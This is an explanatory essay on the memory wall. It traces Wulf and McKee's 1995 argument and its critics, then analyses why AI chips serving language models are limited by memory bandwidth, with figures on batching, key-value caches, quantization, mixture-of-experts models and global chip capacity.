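# The memory wall: memory bandwidth lagging compute as a limit on AI scaling

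## What did Wulf and McKee predict in 1995, and did it happen?

The memory wall is the point at which a computer's memory limits its speed, so a faster processor no longer helps. William Wulf and Sally McKee, two computer scientists at the University of Virginia, named it in a five-page note, *Hitting the Memory Wall* (1994), which appeared in *Computer Architecture News* in March 1995. They were writing about ordinary computers. Today the phrase is used mostly for the chips that train and run AI models, because those chips can do arithmetic much faster than their memory can supply the numbers.

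A processor carries out instructions, such as adding two numbers, in time with a clock, and each tick of the clock is a cycle. The processor can hold very little data itself, so it fetches the rest from main memory. Main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. DRAM is dense and cheap but comparatively slow. SRAM (static random-access memory) is faster but needs four to six transistors per bit, so designers put only a small amount of it on the processor chip. A cache is SRAM that holds copies of recently used data. If the data the processor needs is in the cache, the access is a hit, and the processor keeps working. Otherwise it is a miss, and the processor has to wait for DRAM.

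Latency is the delay between requesting a piece of data and receiving it. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between memory and processor per second. The two can change independently. For example, widening the connection between memory and processor increases bandwidth but doesn't make the first piece of data arrive sooner.

### The argument

Wulf and McKee started from the textbook formula for the average time to reach a piece of data:

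$$t_{avg} = p \cdot t_c + (1-p) \cdot t_m$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the data is in the cache, $t_c$ is the time to read the cache and $t_m$ is the time to read DRAM. Wulf and McKee then made two assumptions that favored the cache. The first was that it keeps pace with the processor, so $t_c$ is always one cycle. The second was that it never runs out of room or discards data the program will use again. The only misses left are compulsory misses, which happen when a program accesses data for the first time and which a bigger cache can't prevent.

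In most programs, 20 to 40% of instructions refer to memory. Wulf and McKee assumed 20%, which means that a processor completing one instruction per cycle accesses memory once every five cycles. If the average access takes longer than five cycles, memory speed alone determines how long the program takes.

If 1% of accesses miss the cache, and in 1995 a hit takes 1 cycle and a miss takes 4, the average access takes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03 cycles, so misses barely matter. But if processors get 80% faster each year and DRAM only 7%, the number of processor cycles a miss takes grows by a factor of 1.8/1.07, or about 1.68, every year. After ten years a miss takes about 726 cycles and the average access takes 0.99 + 7.26 = 8.25, the figure Wulf and McKee gave for 2005. They gave 1.52 cycles for 2000 and 98.8 for 2010. The average passes five cycles in about 2004.

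Obviously the growth rates are doing most of the work. Rerunning the formula from 1995 with other values gives the following dates:

| Processor speed, growth per year | DRAM speed, growth per year | Accesses that miss | Average access passes 5 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 1% | about 2004 |
| 50% | 7% | 1% | about 2009 |
| 20% | 7% | 1% | about 2035 |
| 20% | 1% | 1% | about 2022 |
| 5% | 7% | 1% | never |
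| 80% | 7% | 0.1% | about 2008 |
| 20% | 7% | 0.1% | about 2055 |

Published estimates support the alternative rates. Machanick's 2002 survey, *Approaches to Addressing the Memory Wall*, treated 50% a year as a conservative figure for processors. For the years after 2004, *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) quotes Bill Dally of the chip maker Nvidia, who had predicted 19% a year for a single stream of instructions and later put the true figure closer to 5%. The 7% for DRAM looks too high. *A Case for Transparent Reliability in DRAM Systems* (2022) reports that the median delays in manufacturers' datasheets shrank by just under 3% a year between 1970 and 2000, and by roughly 1% a year from 2000 to 2015.

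With growth rates closer to the real history (processors improving 50% a year until 2004 and 20% afterwards, DRAM 3% until 2000 and 1% afterwards), the wall arrives in about 2011. If the 20% is replaced with Dally's 5%, it arrives in the early 2030s. Since one uncertain input shifts the date by more than twenty years, the dates aren't very reliable forecasts, though the mechanism may still be sound.

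### Access time and bandwidth

The formula is about access time and has no term for bandwidth. Wulf and McKee mention bandwidth only in passing, when they dismiss prefetching (requesting data before the program needs it). They assume the machine is already using all of its memory bandwidth. That is a large assumption, because a machine with spare bandwidth can request many pieces of data early and hide much of the delay.

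Ousterhout (1990) gave the bandwidth version of this warning earlier, in *Why Aren't Operating Systems Getting Faster As Fast as Hardware?* He timed ten machines on a set of small tests, one of which copied large blocks of memory. The slowest machine, a MicroVAX II that he rated at 0.9 million instructions per second, copied 3.3 megabytes per second. A DECstation 5000, which he rated at 18 million, twenty times as fast, copied only 12.6 megabytes per second, less than four times as much. Ousterhout attributed part of the shortfall to a one-off change in processor design. He still expected memory to fall further behind, partly because workstation makers were under pressure to cut costs and might skimp on it, and he warned that memory could come to limit some classes of applications.

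Later papers sometimes run the two arguments together. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, quote Ousterhout accurately but then describe the 1995 argument as a case where 80% of the data is in the cache and DRAM has to supply the other 20%. In the original, 20% is the share of instructions that refer to memory at all, and the share of accesses that miss is 1% or less. The difference isn't trivial. A 20% miss rate in the formula would have put the wall in early 1998. (The evidence that Gholami and colleagues collected on AI hardware doesn't depend on this point.)

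### Ertl's objection

Anton Ertl, a computer scientist in Vienna, thinks the central argument is wrong. In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, an undated web page, he objects to the assumption of a fixed miss rate. The number of compulsory (first-time) misses depends on how much memory a program touches, and hardly at all on how many instructions it runs. A program that reads a gigabyte and computes on it for a minute has as many of these misses as one that reads the same gigabyte and computes for a day. Ertl calculates the time lost by dividing the memory used by the bandwidth, and gets a few seconds at most on the fast machines of his day. Designers can also reduce the number of misses by fetching more neighboring data each time. Intel's 486 processor fetched 16 bytes per miss, and the Pentium 4's second-level cache fetched 128.

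Much of the original argument still holds for a single program that nobody changes, because its instructions and data stay the same, and so does its miss rate. If the program computes for 100 seconds and its first-time fetches take another 2, a processor 100 times as fast cuts the total from 102 seconds to 3, of which memory accounts for two. Further improvements to the processor can save at most one more second. This is the wall Wulf and McKee described, but it is not much of a threat to this program because the memory fetches take only two seconds.

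The argument breaks when it is extended from one program to every program. People use faster machines to run bigger calculations, and then it matters whether the data grows as fast as the arithmetic. A program that reuses each piece of data many times avoids the memory wall, while one that sweeps once through a huge dataset hits it. Engineers call the ratio of arithmetic to data moved "arithmetic intensity", and it matters a great deal for AI chips. The table's rows for a 0.1% miss rate show that a program with a tenth of the misses hits the wall only about four years later if processors improve by 80% a year, but twenty years later if they improve by 20%. So the objection gets stronger as processor growth slows.

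Real caches, however, run out of room, and programs then miss repeatedly on data they have used before. The perfect cache left out all of those misses. Ertl accepts that the gap between processors and memory was widening and that some programs are memory-bound, meaning that memory limits their speed. He doubts only that the number of such programs had to grow, since caches and software were also improving.

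### What happened

Wulf and McKee noted that every forecast of an end to computer progress in the previous thirty years had failed because it rested on unstated assumptions that later events overturned, and they wrote that their own was "probably wrong too". According to slides from the Hot Chips conference, their paper provoked many follow-up papers, which made different assumptions and predicted different dates but mostly reached the same conclusion. There was also some name-calling.

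Some programs did hit the memory wall at about the predicted time. In *Perspectives on the Memory Wall*, McKee (2003) reported that processors were idle 65% of the time in commercial transaction processing and 95% of the time in some scientific programs. But she attributed the idle time to poor reuse of data and competition for shared resources, not to first-time misses, on which the original argument had rested entirely. She revisited the 1995 note and the controversy around it in a 2004 retrospective, *Reflections on the Memory Wall*.

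Other programs did not hit the wall. Hashemi (2016), in *On-Chip Mechanisms to Reduce Effective Memory Access Latency*, looked at a standard suite of test programs on a processor with a megabyte of last-level cache. The memory-intensive programs spent over half of their cycles waiting for main memory, and the rest spent under 20%. This split is roughly what one would expect from Ertl's argument, and it is hard to reconcile with a wall that every program hits.

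The assumption that processors would get 80% faster each year failed most clearly. Clock speeds stopped climbing in the 2000s, mainly because of electrical power. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that faster clocks need more power, and chips already used so much that using more made little economic sense. Caches also grew from kilobytes to megabytes, and designers moved memory controllers onto the processor chip, both of which helped reduce memory delays. In late 2008 the supercomputing news site HPCwire put a cache miss at 100 cycles or more, while the growth rates of 1995 imply about 3,500 for that year. However, DRAM access times improved even less than Wulf and McKee had assumed, which widened the gap between processor and memory speeds.

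When clock speeds stopped rising, chip makers put several processors, or cores, on each chip. When one core is waiting for data, others can work, so the delay on any single request, or latency, matters less. But all the cores share the same memory and together request far more data per second, so they need more bandwidth. Shalf (2007), in *About Memory Bandwidth*, listed "memory bandwidth starvation" among the worries about the new chips, though he didn't regard it as a new problem. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories simulated chips with up to 32 cores running programs that search very large databases. HPCwire reported that performance rose modestly up to eight cores, then declined, and fell steeply beyond sixteen. These programs access memory unpredictably, so they are close to a worst case.

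The shift suited memory makers, who find bandwidth much easier to improve than latency. *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing* (Patterson, 2004) found that bandwidth had improved 120- to 2,200-fold across four technologies over 20 to 25 years, while latency had improved only 4- to 20-fold. For DRAM chips from 1999 to 2017, the dissertation *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems* (2017) reports a 20-fold gain in bandwidth and a 1.3-fold gain in latency. More bandwidth can't make up for slow latency in every program. The same dissertation cites a Google study in which latency mattered more than bandwidth for the programs in the company's data centers.

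### From computers to AI chips

AI computation splits easily into parallel pieces, so its memory problem is mostly one of bandwidth. It usually runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), which were originally designed to draw images. They take the many-core idea to an extreme, with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Gholami and colleagues point out that designers of AI chips have often given up cache to make room for more arithmetic units. Arithmetic is usually counted in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second.

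Most leading AI chips use HBM (high-bandwidth memory) to supply their many processing units with data. HBM consists of stacks of ordinary DRAM right beside the processor, joined to it by a very wide connection. This connection typically runs through an interposer, a thin base layer full of fine wiring. HBM moves far more data per second than conventional DRAM, but each request takes about as long.

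The model takes up most of this memory. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and large models have billions of them. At two bytes each, a billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes. Most AI chips in 2020 had about 50 megabytes of fast memory on or near the chip, according to *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020), so a billion-parameter model would have needed about 40 times that much. The chip therefore has to fetch the parameters from DRAM.

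Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts tokens in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the errors. The chips also have to store intermediate results. Developers often discard some of these and recalculate them later, which can cut the memory needed by up to a factor of five for 20% more computation, according to Gholami and colleagues. In 1994, Wulf and McKee included trading computation for storage in a list of possible remedies that they called "probably all bogus". Inference is the use of the finished model. The model can take in many tokens of a prompt at a time, but it normally writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

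## Why do AI chips spend time waiting for memory?

An AI chip waits for memory when a task's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs per byte moved to or from memory, is too low. The threshold is the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. A task below this threshold is memory-bound, meaning the chip finishes its arithmetic on one piece of data before the next arrives. Faster memory wouldn't help a task above the threshold, which is compute-bound. A chip can fetch new data while it calculates, so a task takes roughly as long as the slower of the two activities.

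Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip used in many published measurements, performs about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and reads 3.35 terabytes per second from its HBM. It can therefore perform about 600 FLOP for each byte it reads. Adding two long lists of 8-bit numbers takes only one operation for every three bytes moved (two in, one out), so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99.9% of the time.

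Language models mostly multiply matrices, and large matrices escape the problem. Multiplying two square matrices with $d$ rows and columns takes about $2d^3$ FLOP, because each of the $d^2$ results needs about $d$ multiplications and $d$ additions. But the chip only has to read two matrices and write one, which is $3d^2$ values. At one byte per value, the arithmetic intensity $I$ is

$$I = \frac{2d^3}{3d^2} = \frac{2d}{3}$$

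On an H100 the break-even is a matrix about 900 wide. (This assumes that the chip moves each value only once, so real programs need somewhat larger matrices.)

Multiplying a matrix by a vector, a single column of numbers, by contrast takes $2d^2$ FLOP on $d^2$ values, or 2 FLOP per byte, however large the matrix is. During training or when reading a prompt, a model processes many tokens at once, and their vectors form a matrix. When writing an answer, it processes only one new token at each step, so it has to multiply a matrix by a single vector.

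Gholami and colleagues showed the difference on an Intel server processor by comparing GPT-2, an early model that writes one token at a time, with BERT, which takes in a whole text at once. Both used 8-bit numbers and a batch size of one (in serving, batch size is the number of requests the chip processes together). GPT-2 has nearly the same design as BERT-Base, the smaller version of BERT, and needs about the same number of FLOP, but it was considerably slower at every text length. It was also slower than BERT-Large, which needs more FLOP. GPT-2's arithmetic intensity was orders of magnitude lower. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because it used an ordinary CPU and small models. Gholami and colleagues also noted that large batches could change the result.

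### Generating text on an H100

A dense model uses all of its parameters, or weights, for every token. If it has 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, they occupy 70 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them from memory, and it has to do so for every new token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic for each token is 140 billion FLOP, which takes 0.07 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't generate more than about 48 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle 99.7% of the time.

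The obvious fix is to serve many users at once and apply each fetched weight to all of their requests. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper for the research group Epoch AI, gives the batch size at which the arithmetic takes as long as the reading:

$$b^* = \frac{p \cdot C}{2B}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bytes per parameter, $C$ the chip's FLOP/s and $B$ its memory bandwidth. For the H100 at 8 bits, the threshold is about 300 requests, regardless of model size. Adding requests up to that number takes almost no extra time, but adding more slows every request without making tokens any cheaper.

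Measurements on real GPUs fit this picture fairly well. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled four models on a version of the H100. The main matrix multiplications ran at 92% of the chip's peak while the models read prompts and at 8% while they generated text for one to eight requests. Waiting for memory made up 70 to 84% of the delay between instructions during generation, compared with 19 to 36% while reading prompts. Even the 8% overstates the useful work, because the H100's matrix units work on blocks of 64 rows. With a single request, they fill 63 rows with zeros, and the counter includes those zeros as work.

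On slower chips, the simple calculation is close to exact. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) tested a desktop machine whose memory delivers 273 gigabytes per second, about a twelfth of the H100's bandwidth. Dense models took 1.12 to 1.27 times as long per token as reading their weights alone would take.

Fast chips use well under their full memory bandwidth when they serve few users. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 serving one request used 27% of its memory bandwidth, while the much slower Nvidia L4 used 79%. *RPU* (2026) found a similar 32% on H100s that shared a model between them, and attributes this to the overhead of launching many small operations and to memory latency that the chip can't overlap with arithmetic. So some of the waiting comes from latency and software,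 and more bandwidth wouldn't remove it.

### The key-value cache

Besides the weights, the chip has to read stored data about the earlier text. To produce a new token, a language model compares the latest token with every earlier one, a step called attention. For each earlier token, the model needs two sets of numbers, a key and a value. The server stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them every time, and the chip rereads the whole cache for each new token. Requests can share the weights, but each request needs its own cache because it has its own text.

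Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers (successive stages of calculation), each with 8 key-value heads, or separate sets of keys and values, of width 128. At 8 bits, one token of text takes up

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 = 163{,}840 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 164 kilobytes. A context (the text the model is working from) of 100,000 tokens then takes up 16 gigabytes and adds about 5 milliseconds to every new token. The table shows how quickly this adds up. It uses the speed of one H100 and assumes 64 query heads, the parallel comparisons that attention makes, as in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

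| Requests | Context per request | Reading time per step | Arithmetic time per step | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negligible | 21 ms | 0.07 ms | 70 GB |
| 300 | negligible | 21 ms | 21 ms | 70 GB |
| 300 | 1,000 tokens | 36 ms | 21 ms | 119 GB |
| 1 | 100,000 tokens | 26 ms | 0.2 ms | 86 GB |
| 300 | 100,000 tokens | about 1,490 ms | 60 ms | about 5,000 GB |

Each extra request in a batch adds 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic on the weights and about 0.05 milliseconds of memory reading for each thousand tokens of context. Beyond roughly 1,500 tokens, which is a short context by current standards, each request adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so no batch size makes this model compute-bound.

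Erdil derives a ceiling of $2g/p$ FLOP per byte on the intensity of attention, where $g$ is the number of query heads that share each stored key and value and $p is the number of bytes each stored number takes. The ceiling doesn't depend on batch size or context length, and in the example it is 16 FLOP per byte, against the 600 the chip needs. *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026) measured attention in Mistral-7B, where four query heads share each key and value and each number takes two bytes, so the ceiling is 4 FLOP per byte. The measured intensity was 3.8 to 4.0 at every setting, with batches of 4 to 258 requests and contexts of up to about 16,600 tokens. At the largest batch, attention used 92% of the memory bandwidth of the H100 being tested (a version with slower memory) but performed under 6 trillion FLOP/s, out of the 989 trillion the chip can do at that precision.

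AI agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools and reading the results, make these waits for memory worse. *About InferenceX*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the firm's test built from recorded coding sessions, in which each turn carries the whole history so far and a session may branch into several sub-agents. Servers save a lot of arithmetic by keeping the cache from earlier turns and processing only the new text. But with so little new text to process, reading the prompt behaves like generation. When Siavashi and colleagues reused the cache for over 99% of a prompt, the matrix multiplications fell from 92% of peak to 23%. This was an extreme case, and a turn that adds a long document would stay closer to peak.

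Memory capacity also limits batch size. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the example model leaves 10 gigabytes for caches, enough for about 61,000 tokens in total. One 100,000-token request doesn't fit, and 300 simultaneous requests would get about 200 tokens each. The batch needed to keep the arithmetic units busy is therefore impractical on a single chip, so providers spread the model over several.

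Erdil thinks memory capacity rarely limits fast service on Nvidia hardware. Reading all 80 gigabytes of a chip's memory takes 24 milliseconds, so a chip that read all of it for every token couldn't exceed about 41 tokens per second. This seems right for data that the chip reads at every step, but it doesn't cover the cache of an agent that is waiting for a tool to finish, which takes up space without using bandwidth. The server can delete the cache, but then it has to recompute it when the agent resumes.

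### What software can do

Batching is the simplest remedy because it doesn't change the model. But it needs enough simultaneous users, and it makes each of them wait longer for the next token. The gains also shrink as batches grow. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) raised the batch size from 1 to 256 on an H100 running a small model, and total output rose only 34-fold because attention had used up the memory bandwidth. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an earlier test on Nvidia's A800 in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6.

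Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so the chip has fewer bytes to read. On the desktop machine that Bhimani and colleagues tested, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 72 milliseconds per token at 16 bits, 41 at 8 bits and 26 at 4 bits. Quantization loses some accuracy, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that good methods compress weights to three or four bits with little loss. The intermediate results are harder to compress, because a few of them are around a hundred times larger than the rest. Quantization doesn't necessarily make a model compute-bound. An H100 can read 8-bit weights twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but it also does the arithmetic twice as fast, so the break-even batch stays at about 300.

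Developers can also shrink the key-value cache by designing the model so that its query heads share keys and values. In the example model, 64 query heads share 8 sets. Without sharing, its cache would be eight times as large, or 131 gigabytes for a 100,000-token context. In Patel and Singh's figures, Llama 2 70B, which uses sharing, needs a smaller cache than the much smaller Llama 2 7B, which doesn't. Sharing a single set among all the heads saves the most memory but reduces quality somewhat.

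The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed record per token in each layer. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3's cache takes about 60 kilobytes per token, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2, a smaller model with conventional sharing. The method requires about four times as much arithmetic for attention. Models that use it can become compute-bound at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, so a long context doesn't necessarily make a model memory-bound. It does for most conventional designs. Erdil estimates that they would need around 100 query heads per stored key and value to avoid being memory-bound at long contexts, but the leading open models he looked at had 4 to 12.

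Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one reading of the weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The acceptance rule gives the output exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone. If the large model accepts each token with 80% probability, a draft of four yields about three tokens on average. The pass also reads the key-value cache only once for the whole draft, which batching can't achieve. However, the small model takes up memory and running time, and the arithmetic on rejected tokens is wasted. That arithmetic adds almost no time while the chip is waiting for memory, but it adds more when a large batch already keeps the chip busy.

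A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. With a single user, this means each token takes much less time. Bhimani and colleagues compared two models from the Qwen family at 16-bit precision. A dense model with 27 billion parameters took 229 milliseconds per token, while a sparse model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token took 34 milliseconds.

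With many users the saving in memory traffic shrinks, because different requests call on different experts. Erdil's formula for the expected share of experts that the chip has to read is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)^b$$

where $s$ is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses, and $b$ is the batch size. It assumes that tokens choose experts at random. With 128 experts and 8 per token, $s$ is 16. One request then reads 6% of the experts, but 32 requests together read 87%, while the arithmetic per token is still only a sixteenth of what a dense model would need. For the experts, the break-even batch rises from about 300 requests to almost 5,000. All the experts also have to stay in memory. So mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic more reliably than they save memory, and in large-scale serving they can be more memory-bound than dense ones.

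### Speed against cost

A provider can also pay for more speed by splitting a model over more chips, each of which reads only its share of the weights. Erdil's paper models this choice for H100s rented at $2 an hour. Reading time falls as chips are added, but the chips have to combine their partial results about four times in every layer, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. Past some number of chips, the exchanges add more time than the faster reading saves, so each model has a maximum speed on given hardware, however much the provider spends.

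In the model, that maximum is 189 tokens per second per user for Llama 3 70B at 8 bits with speculative decoding, using 24 chips. If customers value speed highly but still care about price, the best compromise is 107 tokens per second on 7 chips, at 27 cents per million tokens. The batch size there is 136, well below the break-even of about 300. With larger batches, the chips must exchange more data, so the provider leaves some arithmetic capacity unused to answer faster. Erdil estimates that chips use three to five times less of their arithmetic capacity when generating short-context text than when reading prompts, which would help explain why providers charge less for input tokens than for output tokens.

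These figures are calculated, not measured. Erdil found that they agreed reasonably well with the speeds and prices of commercial providers in 2024, although he set his assumption about how much customers value speed partly to match those data.

Extra memory bandwidth helps surprisingly little when serving short-context requests at high speed, because the delay in exchanging results between chips is the tighter limit. Epoch AI's rule is that maximum speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth raises the maximum speed by only about 26%. Groq's chips keep their data in SRAM and have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The rule predicts that they should be about three times as fast, and Erdil found them two to three times as fast as the quickest Nvidia-based service.

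Long contexts make memory bandwidth the limit again. With a 100,000-token context, Mistral Large 2 has to read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token it generates. Even at the H100's full bandwidth, those reads alone cost about $6 per million tokens, and batching can't reduce that cost.

The gap between short and long contexts also shows up on newer hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares 2026 systems at 200 tokens per second per user. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, Nvidia's B300 ran the sparse model DeepSeek V4 Pro at that speed for $1.41 per million tokens. On the long-context agent test, none of the four systems with results could reach that speed at any price. Memory is probably not the only reason, since agent sessions also strain scheduling and cache reuse.

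## Is memory still falling behind, and what does that do to the world's AI capacity?

Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth for decades, but on Nvidia's main AI chips the gap has hardly changed since 2022. Designers have held it steady by spending much more on memory, which is now the largest cost in an AI chip.

### The gap on a single chip

Gholami and colleagues fitted growth rates to 20 years of server hardware specifications. Peak FLOP/s grew 3.0-fold every two years, or about 60,000-fold in total; DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold, or about 100-fold in total; and bandwidth between chips grew 1.4-fold, or about 30-fold in total. They attribute more than a tenfold gain in FLOP/s to the use of shorter numbers, as hardware moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing the 60,000-fold growth by ten still leaves a rate of about 2.4-fold every two years, well ahead of memory.

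Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design at the memory maker Micron, gave similar rates at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026), Micron's presentation put the growth of compute at about 3-fold every two years and of HBM bandwidth at under 2-fold. Micron sells HBM, so it has an interest in presenting memory as the bottleneck. The published specifications of Nvidia's chips offer a simple check:

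| Chip | First shipped | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 2020 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |

The H100 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, and the other bandwidths come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*. The A100's arithmetic speed is calculated from Epoch AI's sales database, which counts one A100 as 0.315 of an H100. The B200's 16-bit speed is calculated as a quarter of its 4-bit speed, because these chips double their speed each time the number of bits halves.

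From the A100 to the B200, arithmetic throughput grew 7.2-fold and memory bandwidth 4-fold in about four years, or 2.7-fold and 2-fold every two years. These rates are close to Micron's figures. But nearly all of the divergence happened between the A100 and the H100. From the H100 to the B200, bandwidth grew slightly faster than arithmetic throughput (2.4-fold against 2.3-fold). Whether memory seems to be falling behind therefore depends a lot on which chip the comparison starts from.

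The gap also depends on precision. A B200 does 1,125 FLOP per byte at 4 bits, about seven times the A100's 156 at 16 bits. Most of that difference comes from the switch to 4-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the space, so each byte brings in four times as many numbers to work on. Per number fetched, the A100 does 312 FLOP and the B200 about 560, a 1.8-fold rise.

The correction works only if all the data shrinks together. Servers often store weights at 4 bits but the key-value cache at 8, so the arithmetic on the weights speeds up but the cache takes as long to read as before. Some new hardware also increases only the speed of 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GB300 racks do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than its GB200 racks with the same memory bandwidth, which raises the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth from 1,250 to 1,875 FLOP per byte.

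Comparing the H200 with the H100 gives a rough idea of how much memory matters, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed but the H200 has 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory. In Nvidia's own tests, which GMI Cloud cites, the H200 ran Llama 2 70B up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. The extra bandwidth alone can't explain that speedup, so the extra capacity probably helped too.

GPU memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold per generation while memory latency has not improved, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Software can hide some of the delay. One program, TileRT, overlaps arithmetic, memory access and communication much more tightly than usual. On a single B200 server, it generated up to 500 tokens per second per user, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack running conventional software.

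### The world's stock of chips

The world's total AI compute and memory bandwidth both rise with the number of chips, so they grow far faster than the compute and bandwidth of a single chip. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, growing 4.1-fold a year. That is the bandwidth of about 21 million H100s.

Epoch AI calculated this total by multiplying each quarter's shipments from five designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei) by the bandwidth of each chip. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI estimated the mix with an S-shaped curve fitted to six pieces of public evidence. On that curve, the H200's share rises from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in early 2025. The 90% range is 68 to 75 million TB/s for the total and 4.0- to 4.5-fold for annual growth. These ranges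 mainly reflect uncertainty about which versions of each chip sold most, so the full uncertainty is probably wider. The total also includes chips not yet installed.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, compared with 4.1-fold for bandwidth. These rates would mean memory is catching up, but they are hard to reconcile with the chips' specifications. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, using conversion factors that match 8-bit speeds. On that scale, an A100 has 6.3 TB/s of bandwidth per H100-equivalent, compared with 3.35 for an H100, 4.8 for an H200 and 3.5 for a B200. The sales data for early 2022 consist entirely of A100s, so as newer chips were added, total compute should have grown faster than total bandwidth, not slower.

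The most likely explanation is a difference in how the chips were counted. The bandwidth total covers only chips shipped since 2022, so it starts from zero and grows very fast at first. Compute added up the same way from the sales data also grew more than fivefold in 2023 alone. The 3.3-fold rate describes "available" capacity and may treat older chips differently. Until someone calculates both rates for the same chips over the same period, comparing them doesn't show that memory is catching up.

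In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that compute is growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Because compute is growing more slowly, Epoch AI expects it to determine how fast inference capacity grows in the long run.

### How many tokens can the chips produce?

The same article estimates how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They sit in racks of 72, and the calculation for one GB200 rack shows where memory becomes the limit.

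Take requests with 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 tokens of answer. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request. Reading the weights 1,000 times, once for each token of the answers, takes about 869 milliseconds however many requests share the rack, and the key-value caches add about 0.5 milliseconds per request. A server can read one user's prompt while it generates another's answer, so the arithmetic and the memory reads overlap and the slower one sets the time. For $B$ simultaneous requests, the time in milliseconds is

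$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B)$$

A rack is memory-bound below about 869 requests and compute-bound above that. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the threshold drops to 130 requests because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

Real racks fall well short of this. Epoch AI adjusted the calculation to fit 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version, and found that the systems achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% figure also includes time that chips spend exchanging data, so it understates how well the memory itself performs. On the adjusted figures, the world's GB200s and GB300s could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Capacity falls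 40-fold when prompts are 16 times as long, even though the chips' total FLOP/s stays the same.

In this calculation, the rack processes every prompt from scratch. Servers that reuse an agent's cache skip most of that arithmetic but not the memory reads, so for agents the estimate probably understates both total capacity and how much memory limits it.

On November 9, 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which rates chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index holds the workload fixed and expresses each chip's capacity in GB300-equivalents. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index rates a GB300 at roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work, although the GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit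 FLOP/s.

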